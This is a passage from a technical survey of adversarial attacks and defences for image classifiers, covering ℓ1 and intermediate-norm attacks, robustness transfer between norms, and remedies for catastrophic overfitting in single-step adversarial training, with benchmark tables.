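The exact ℓ1 step would put the whole budget on one coordinate, but a pixel value can change by at most 1 and the usual CIFAR-10 budget is 12, so the attacker has to spread the budget over several coordinates. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, calculate the expected number of coordinates when pixel values are uniformly random. Each value can then move by one half on average, so the expected number is slightly more than 2ε, or about 25 of the 3,072 coordinates for ε = 12.

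Changing 25 coordinates at a time is slow in an attack of 100 steps. Earlier versions of PGD for the ℓ1 norm therefore changed more coordinates per step, but they also wasted budget by projecting onto the ℓ1 ball before clipping to the pixel range [0, 1]. Suppose the clean values are 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 1, and the attack proposes changes of 1.0 and 0.6. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball gives (0.7, 0.3), and clipping reduces this to (0.1, 0.3), a total change of 0.4. The nearest perturbation that meets both limits is (0.1, 0.5), a total of 0.6. Croce and Hein show that this exact projection takes at most a constant factor longer to compute than the ordinary ℓ1 projection.

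ℓ1-APGD uses the exact projection and varies how many coordinates it updates. It starts with a fifth of them and then updates fewer, based on the best perturbation found so far. For the first 60% of its steps, it uses a budget of 3ε and then 2ε, before shrinking the result to fit within ε. On a CIFAR-10 model trained against ℓ2 attacks, 100 steps of ℓ1-APGD reduced accuracy to 30.2%, compared with 35.1% for SLIDE, an earlier PGD attack.

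Training against ℓ1 attacks is also difficult. Maini and colleagues trained a network on ordinary ℓ1 PGD and found that it kept only 7.9% accuracy under a wider set of ℓ1 attacks. Croce and Hein trained on ten steps of ℓ1-APGD and reached about 60%. They suspect that ordinary ℓ1 PGD always changes a similar number of pixels, so the network learns to resist only perturbations of that kind, but they did not test this explanation.

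### Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

ℓ1 attacks tend to be sparse, while ℓ2 attacks tend to spread across many coordinates. In the best single step under an ℓp norm, a coordinate whose gradient is half the largest in magnitude moves half as far as the one with the largest when p = 2, a quarter as far when p = 1.5, and about a tenth as far when p = 1.3.

In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) ran iterative attacks against nine convolutional and transformer models on four image data sets, raising p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. To match the budgets, they chose ε separately for every model, data set and p so that accuracy fell to a third of its clean value. They used two standard measures of sparsity to see how unequal the changes to different pixels were, and measured smoothness in three ways, for example by how little a perturbation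 changes when blurred.

Smoothness increased with p up to about p = 1.4, then levelled off. Sparsity peaked near p = 1.3 and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. The best compromise between the two was usually at a p between 1.3 and 1.5, close to 1.3 for convolutional networks and somewhat higher for transformers.

The peak is surprising, since the formula for a single step implies that sparsity should keep rising as p falls. The experiment cannot show whether the norm is responsible, because Duhme and colleagues used ℓ1-APGD at p = 1 and a Frank-Wolfe attack at larger p. They acknowledge that the change of algorithm affected the results, but their text is inconsistent about which algorithm gives sparser perturbations. The location of the best compromise also depends on their choice to rescale each measure to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them.

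### Whether ℓ1 attacks need large changes

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, fixed the ℓ1 budget and capped the change to any one coordinate. They lowered the cap in stages from 1, which is no restriction, to 2/255, and at each stage ran three ℓ1 attacks with an exact projection onto the combined limits. For each attack and model, they looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

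The experiments covered three attacks on six ordinarily trained models, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A cap of 32/255 or lower was enough in all 18 combinations. At the chosen caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success, its largest single change fell by 80%, and its effective support nearly tripled. Effective support is ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which equals k when k coordinates change by the same amount and the rest don't change.

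On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an ℓ1 budget of 20, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 89.0% of images with no cap on the change to each value and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. Under that cap, using the whole budget requires changing at least 1,275 values. The cap is equivalent to a max-norm limit of 4/255, and the capped perturbations use less than 1% of the total change that limit allows.

The cap has to apply during the attack. When Shirian and colleagues clipped finished ℓ1-APGD perturbations on CIFAR-10 to 16/255, the success rate was 46.7%, compared with 92.2% when the attack respected the cap throughout. For another attack, FMN, the rates were 3.8% and 91.9%. An attack that respects the cap from the start can use the budget that clipping would remove on other pixels.

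The uncapped attacks are an imperfect baseline. On an ImageNet vision transformer, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so a perfect attack could not succeed more often with the cap. The uncapped search must have missed some successful perturbations. The study therefore shows how these particular attacks behave rather than how much the cap weakens the best possible attacker.

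Models trained for robustness gave mixed results. On a network trained against ℓ1 attacks, the 95% criterion could still be met with a cap of 32/255. On two transformers trained against max-norm attacks, ℓ1-APGD met it only without a cap. This makes sense because their training teaches them to resist small changes everywhere, so large local changes work better. But SLIDE met the criterion on one of these transformers with a cap of 4/255, so the pattern depends on the attack.

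### Does robustness carry over?

In experiments by Araujo and colleagues on CIFAR-10, defences against one norm gave partial protection against another. With equal-volume budgets, an undefended network had 0% accuracy under both max-norm and ℓ2 PGD. Training against max-norm attacks gave 43% accuracy under max-norm PGD and 37% under ℓ2 PGD, while training against ℓ2 attacks gave 37% and 52%, respectively. Araujo and colleagues take the vanishing overlap between balls of equal volume as a reason to expect that a defence against one norm will fail against another, but attacks do not choose points in the ball at random.

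Measurements by Araujo and colleagues also suggest why the transfer is incomplete. When they ran ℓ2 PGD on an undefended network, the largest change to any coordinate averaged 0.075. On the network trained against max-norm attacks, it averaged 0.200. The ℓ2 budget was the same, but the attack concentrated more of it on a few pixels.

Maini and colleagues compared all three norms on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12. The last column of the table gives the union accuracy, the share of images a model classifies correctly under every attack in the test.

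| Training attacks | Clean | Max norm | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| All three, average loss | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| All three, highest loss | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The paper's own method, multi steepest descent (MSD), computes the best step under each norm at every iteration, projects each result onto that norm's ball, and continues from the result with the highest loss. The other two combined methods run a separate attack for each norm from start to finish.

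Protection against max-norm attacks carried over well to ℓ2 attacks but poorly to ℓ1 attacks. On MNIST, though, it hardly carried over to either. A network with 90.3% accuracy under max-norm attacks had 13.6% under ℓ2 attacks and 4.2% under ℓ1 attacks. Maini and colleagues found that such networks learn first-layer filters that act as thresholds, which remove small changes to every pixel but not large changes to a few pixels.

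The ℓ1 figures in the table are probably too high. When Croce and Hein tested the MSD model with a stronger set of ℓ1 attacks, its accuracy was 46.5% instead of 53.0%. Union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under any single norm, so the true union accuracy must be below the reported 47.0%. In the same tests, a model trained against max-norm attacks had an accuracy of 4.9%.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that penalising the ℓ1 norm of the gradient also reduced its ℓ2 norm in proportion, and suggested that protection against one attack norm extends to others. These are the dual norms that determine the strength of max-norm and ℓ2 attacks, respectively. But the strength of an ℓ1 attack depends on the largest gradient entry, which can remain large while the other two norms fall.

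*Auto-ART* (2026) evaluated ten models from RobustBench under several norms and found that the gap persists. Accuracy under the worst norm was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than under the max norm, and models trained against max-norm attacks were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks.

In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) train one model against ℓ1 attacks and another against max-norm attacks, then connect the two by a curve in parameter space along which the loss stays low. Models near each end are most robust to the norm used there, while ℓ2 robustness peaks in between. For some layers, the final network has versions from several points on the curve and chooses among them for each input, so one set of parameters doesn't have to resist every norm. On CIFAR-100, its union accuracy was 2.37 percentage points above that of the strongest earlier method they tested, and on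 a 100-class version of ImageNet it was 2.13 points above.

Union accuracies are comparable only when the budgets are the same. *S2O* (2026) evaluates its models with two sets of budgets. One set uses 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 2/255 for the max norm. The other also uses 12 for ℓ1, but raises the budgets to 1.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for the max norm.

### Norms and human perception

The main criticism of all these norms is that none of them matches how similar images look to people. Shirian and colleagues cite Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, who argued in 2018 that two images can be close in an ℓp norm without looking alike. Conversely, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of values considerably, although a viewer would hardly notice.

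A better choice of p cannot solve this, because an ℓp norm depends only on the sizes of the changes, not on their signs or positions. For example, brightening every pixel by 8/255 and adding a fine pattern of plus and minus 8/255 have the same ℓp norm for every p, but the first looks like a slight change of exposure and the second like visible grain. Measures that compare images using a trained network's features can distinguish such cases. By two of these measures, the capped ℓ1-APGD perturbations on the ImageNet ResNet-50 left images more than 60% closer to the originals than the uncapped ones did. Shirian and colleagues caution that this does not establish what people would notice.

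Defenders of the norms, such as Carlini and colleagues (2019), reply that the norms are test cases, not models of perception. Maini and colleagues describe robustness to several norms as a step towards general robustness. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) offers some support for this view. Its experiments started with a CIFAR-10 model trained against max-norm attacks and trained it further on one attack at a time. Training on ℓp attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which alter meaningful properties of an image, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to ℓp attacks.

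Failing the max-norm test is stronger evidence about a model's robustness than passing it, because a model that passes may still fail when an attacker changes 25 of the input's 3,072 values.

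## What goes wrong when a model is trained against single steps?

Training on FGM perturbations lowers the surrogate loss, which is the loss at the one input the attack returns. This loss can fall because the model becomes robust, with low loss across the whole perturbation set. It can also fall because the single step now leads to a low-loss input, even though the loss is still high elsewhere in the set.

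Suppose moving a fraction *t* of the way along the FGSM step changes the loss by *a* · *t*(1 − *t*), where *a* is positive. The slope at the clean input is positive, so FGSM takes the full step, which leaves the loss unchanged. Half the step would raise it by *a*/4. FGSM training does nothing to keep *a* small, because *a* does not affect the loss at either end of the step.

Kurakin and colleagues recorded an early sign of this problem in 2016. An Inception v3 model they trained on single steps toward the least likely class kept 73.9% accuracy against such steps at ε = 16/255, but only 1.5% when the attack repeated the step. These figures come from the trained model, so they don't show when the gap appeared during training.

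### Recognising the collapse

In catastrophic overfitting, the gap opens suddenly. In a typical example from *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM from random starting points and a budget of 16/255. The final network had 80.8% accuracy on clean images, 76.6% under FGSM and 0% under ten-step PGD.

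According to *SORA*, the collapse often takes less than one epoch, and most single-step methods cannot recover from it. Clean accuracy does not fall, and accuracy under FGSM may even exceed it, so neither measure reveals the collapse. Step length also matters. In one collapsed network trained at 8/255, accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at 2/255 but remained high at 6/255. The harmful inputs were part of the way along the training step, as in the example above.

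An evaluator can detect the collapse by running PGD on held-out images during training, but this takes extra computation and only reveals a collapse that has already begun. Gradient alignment can give an earlier warning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed this measure in 2020. It is the cosine of the angle between two input gradients,

cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)),

where each coordinate of η is random noise between −ε and ε. Alignment is 1 if the loss is linear and falls as the gradient's direction varies more. Their training method, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low alignment. High alignment alone does not make a model robust, because a linear model can still be steep.

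*SORA* measures alignment between the input used to compute the attack and the perturbed input. Training already backpropagates from the perturbed input to update the parameters, so it only has to continue one layer further to obtain the second gradient. For a short step αv, with H the matrix of second derivatives of the loss,

1 − alignment ≈ (α²/2) ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖g‖²,

where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv perpendicular to g. The parallel part changes the gradient's length but not its direction. In one CIFAR-10 run, both versions of alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

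### Rival explanations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the collapse to a loss of gradient alignment, meaning that the gradient changes direction within the perturbation set. A single step then no longer approximates the worst-case perturbation, and training on it leaves the model vulnerable to other perturbations in the set.

Golgooni and colleagues (2021) blame tiny gradient entries, because FGSM still moves the corresponding coordinates by the full ε, and even slight curvature can then lower the loss. Their method, ZeroGrad, leaves those coordinates unchanged. *SORA* supports this explanation with a second-order argument that pairs each gradient entry with an eigenvalue of H, but this pairing is valid only if H is diagonal.

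Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, link catastrophic overfitting to concentrated gradients. If a few coordinates hold most of the gradient, the sign step still spreads the perturbation evenly across coordinates, so it points in a very different direction from the gradient.

Zhao and colleagues compare a collapsed network with one that has a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular pattern (the trigger) in the input. They argue that FGSM perturbations contain a weak pattern common to all images of a class, and that the network learns to recognise the class from it. This is similar to label leaking, and it fits He and colleagues' finding that collapsed networks often predict whatever label the attacker used to compute the perturbation.

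### What evidence separates them?

Much of the evidence is that a remedy based on one explanation prevents the collapse. This is weak support, because remedies based on all four have worked in some experiments. To test for a trigger, Zhao and colleagues penalised perturbations for resembling the average perturbation of their class. Final accuracy under 50-step PGD rose from 0% to 21.0%. (The sign function has no useful derivative, so they presumably used a smooth substitute for it in the penalty.)

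Another of their measurements fits the trigger explanation less well. Before the collapse, the perturbations for different classes formed distinct groups, but afterwards they overlapped completely. Zhao and colleagues infer that the class pattern makes up only a small part of each perturbation. They also found that collapsed networks contain a few unusually large weights. Penalising these weights prevented the collapse in all three runs, but ordinary ℓ2 regularisation did not.

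Direct comparisons between GradAlign and ZeroGrad give conflicting results. In tests by Zhao and colleagues at a perturbation budget of 16/255, GradAlign collapsed in all three runs and ZeroGrad in none. Mehouachi and Jabari used a wider network at the same budget and report 26.2% accuracy for GradAlign and 14.7% for ZeroGrad under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The outcome seems to depend on the network and training settings, so these comparisons do not show which explanation is right.

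Mehouachi and Jabari also found that ℓ2 training remained stable at 32/255 while max-norm training collapsed at 8/255. But a max-norm perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about 14 times the ℓ2 budget. The difference in stability could therefore come from the perturbation's size rather than its shape.

In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided each CIFAR-10 training batch into four groups by the model's confidence and doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. Larger perturbations could trigger a collapse when applied to the least confident group, but not when applied to the most confident group. Confident predictions have the smallest loss gradients, so small gradients cannot be the whole cause. The result does not rule out ZeroGrad's explanation, because that explanation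 is about how gradient entries compare within the same image.

The explanations may be compatible, because lost alignment and concentrated gradients describe the shape of the loss, while the trigger explanation concerns what the network has learned to recognise. A network that relies on a trigger would also have a strongly curved loss along the attack direction.

### Choosing the norm for each image

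Mehouachi and Jabari respond to concentrated gradients by choosing a different ℓp norm for each training image. They assume that the loss is convex over the perturbation set, so that a maximum lies on the boundary. The worst perturbation must then equal the FGM step computed from the gradient at the perturbed input. Writing h = ∇ℓ(x + δ), this gives the fixed-point equation

δᵢ = ε sign(hᵢ) |hᵢ|^(q−1) / ‖h‖_q^(q−1).

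Evaluating the right-hand side once at δ = 0 gives ordinary FGM, and the training method stops there. Under the ℓ2 norm, repeated evaluation converges if ε is below ‖g‖₂/(2L), where L is the largest curvature in the perturbation set. The smoothness bound guarantees that FGM raises the loss for ε up to four times that limit.

For p above 2, the power q − 1 is less than 1, so the formula becomes infinitely steep as an entry of h approaches zero. The analysis therefore assumes that every gradient entry stays at least a fixed distance from zero on the whole boundary. This is a strong assumption, because a continuous gradient entry cannot change sign without passing through zero. If no entry changed sign anywhere in the perturbation set, FGSM would already find the worst max-norm perturbation.

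To measure how concentrated a gradient is, Mehouachi and Jabari adapt the participation ratio from quantum mechanics:

PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)².

PR₁ ranges from 1, when only one gradient entry is nonzero, to d, when all entries have the same size. For g = (3, −4, 0) it is 1.96, so the gradient effectively has about two coordinates. If no entry is zero, the cosine of the angle between the sign step and the gradient is √(PR₁/d). For a CIFAR-10 image with normally distributed gradient entries, PR₁ is about 1,960 and the angle is 37 degrees.

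Lowering p reduces this angle. How quickly it does so depends on the entropy gap. Let ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁ be each entry's share of the gradient. The gap is

ΔH = Σ ρᵢ log ρᵢ − (1/d) Σ log ρᵢ,

which is zero when all shares are equal. For q close to 1, the cosine between the ℓp step and the gradient is approximately

√(PR₁/d) (1 + (q − 1)ΔH).

Setting this equal to a target cosine τ gives the rule for choosing the norm:

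q = 1 + (τ√(d/PR₁) − 1) / ΔH, and p = q/(q − 1).

The user sets τ by choosing β, the fraction by which to reduce the angle. If the gradient entries are normally distributed, ΔH is log 2, so β = 0.01 gives a p of about 140 and β = 0.1 gives a p of about 16.

A single zero entry in the gradient makes the entropy gap infinite, which sets q to 1 and turns the step back into FGSM. The algorithm avoids this by adding a small constant to every |gᵢ|.

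Lowering p also shortens the step. If all gradient entries on a CIFAR-10 image have the same size, each coordinate moves by only 0.61ε at p = 16. Part of the method's stability may therefore come from smaller perturbations. In tests with a fixed p, training was stable at p = 2 and p = 4 but gave only 20% to 40% accuracy under PGD. On CIFAR-10, training eventually collapsed when p was 32 or more.

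The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. N-FGSM adds stronger noise before the step and does not project the result back onto the perturbation set.

| Budget | FGSM | FGSM, random start | N-FGSM | Adaptive ℓp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 61.6% | 54.9% | 59.8% | 62.1% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 35.8% | 41.7% | 42.4% |
| 12/255 | 0% | 0% | 30.2% | 32.1% |
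| 16/255 | 0% | 0% | 22.5% | 25.9% |

Mehouachi and Jabari elsewhere report 0% under PGD for FGSM with a random start at 8/255, which suggests the two results come from different runs. On ImageNet at 6/255, their method reached 19.8% under PGD, compared with 17.1% for N-FGSM and 0.08% for FGSM. At 2/255, where FGSM did not collapse, all three reached about 38%.

### Replacing the loss with an upper bound

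You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the attack and change the loss that training minimises. Let z and z′ be the logits for the clean and perturbed inputs, p the softmax probabilities at the clean input, and e the vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is at most 1/2, so

ℓ(z′) ≤ ℓ(z) + ⟨p − e, z′ − z⟩ + ¼‖z′ − z‖₂².

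In the earlier three-class example, a perturbation changes the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (1, 2, 0) and raises the loss to 1.41, and the bound is 1.49.

This bound applies only to the input that the attack returns, so it does not bound the robust loss. It can still discourage a network from inferring the label from the perturbation, because its last term penalises any large change in the logits. For example, if the perturbation changes the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (6, 1, 0), the loss at the perturbed input is only 0.01, but the bound is 3.07.

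On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, replacing the ordinary loss with the bound raised N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.2% to 47.0% and increased training time from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. GradAlign improved from 45.8% to 47.3%, and PGD training from 48.3% to 49.9%. But FGSM with a random start fell from 43.3% to 38.5%. You and Lee suggest that its perturbations were too poor to guide training. Gradually returning to the ordinary loss usually preserved more clean accuracy but gave a smaller gain in robustness.

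### Adjusting the step length

*SORA* uses curvature to decide how far to step. Let s = sign(g). A second-order approximation of the loss along the sign direction is

ℓ(x + αs) ≈ ℓ(x) + α‖g‖₁ + ½α² sᵀHs.

If sᵀHs is negative, this is highest at α* = −‖g‖₁/(sᵀHs). The gradient g′ after a step of length α gives an estimate of sᵀHs without computing H:

α* = α/(1 − r), where r = ⟨s, g′⟩/‖g‖₁.

In the example with at(1 − t), the gradient reverses by the end of the step, so r = −1 and the rule correctly halves the step.

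In practice, *SORA* replaces α in the numerator with 0.02, averages r over recent batches and applies the result to the next batch. When r = 0.5, the step is 0.04, or about 10/255. At ε = 8/255, the step cannot exceed 2ε, or 16/255, which it reaches when r is about 0.68. Each coordinate then moves by a random amount between zero and α*. The attack starts from random noise of up to ε and does not project back onto the perturbation set, so a coordinate can end up as far as 3ε from its clean value.

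With the same settings throughout, *SORA* reports these results at 8/255:

| Method | PathMNIST (tissue images), clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

On PathMNIST, removing the curvature-based step length reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random variation between coordinates reduced it by only 0.2 points, although the paper emphasises varied perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the rule gave the longest allowed step in all but a few early batches, so adapting the length could not have made much difference there.

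### Single steps compared with PGD

Pan and Yao's FastAT benchmark (April 2026) does not include SORA or the quadratic bound, but Mehouachi and Jabari tested their own method with the benchmark's code. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the standard deviation over three runs. Training times are for CIFAR-10 and are relative to plain FGSM.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
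|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 3.52 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 1.47 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 1.31 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 19.55 ± 0.11% | 1.33 |
| Adaptive ℓp, noise and logit penalty | 49.62 ± 0.18% | 26.40 ± 0.11% | not tested | 1.42 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 26.20 ± 0.26% | 18.74 ± 0.11% | 0.91 |
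| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% | 2.81 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 0.97 |
| Adaptive ℓp alone | 46.77 ± 0.14% | 24.27 ± 0.57% | not tested | 1.02 |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94 ± 2.19% | 25.00 ± 0.14% | 18.15 ± 1.11% | 0.96 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 0.95 |
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% | 1.00 |
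| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 18.81 ± 0.21% | 1.47 |

LIET, which removes label information during training, comes closest to PGD across the three data sets. It is half a point behind on CIFAR-10, 0.3 points behind on CIFAR-100 and level on Tiny-ImageNet. It takes about 40% of PGD's training time. But it loses clean accuracy, especially on CIFAR-100, where it reaches 50.5% compared with 57.6% for PGD. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from information saved in earlier epochs, reaches 56.6% on CIFAR-100, but on Tiny-ImageNet it needs 18.6 GB of memory, about four times as much as PGD.

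FGSM-RS-CS combines a random start with a penalty for abrupt changes in the loss. It trains in about a quarter of the time PGD takes and is 1.9 points less accurate than PGD on CIFAR-10. Some single-step methods also beat the 44.3% that PGD reaches without weight averaging, but this comparison favours them because the benchmark applies weight averaging to them.

Good results on one data set do not guarantee stability on another. NuAT nearly matches PGD on CIFAR-10 but falls far behind it on the other two data sets. The adaptive ℓp step adds little accuracy once training includes noise and a penalty on logit changes. With the same additions, ordinary FGSM steps reached 49.3% in two CIFAR-10 runs but collapsed in the third.

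The benchmark can understate how often training collapses, because it tests the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD on validation images. On CIFAR-100, for example, adaptive ℓp training without the additions collapsed after the checkpoint that gave the 24.27% in the table, late in training. Ten-step PGD can also miss a failure. ELLE, which penalises nonlinearity in the loss, averaged 50.7% accuracy under ten-step PGD on the CIFAR-10 test set but only 32.5% under AutoAttack. The large spread in the AutoAttack results suggests that two runs were near 47% and one was near 3%.
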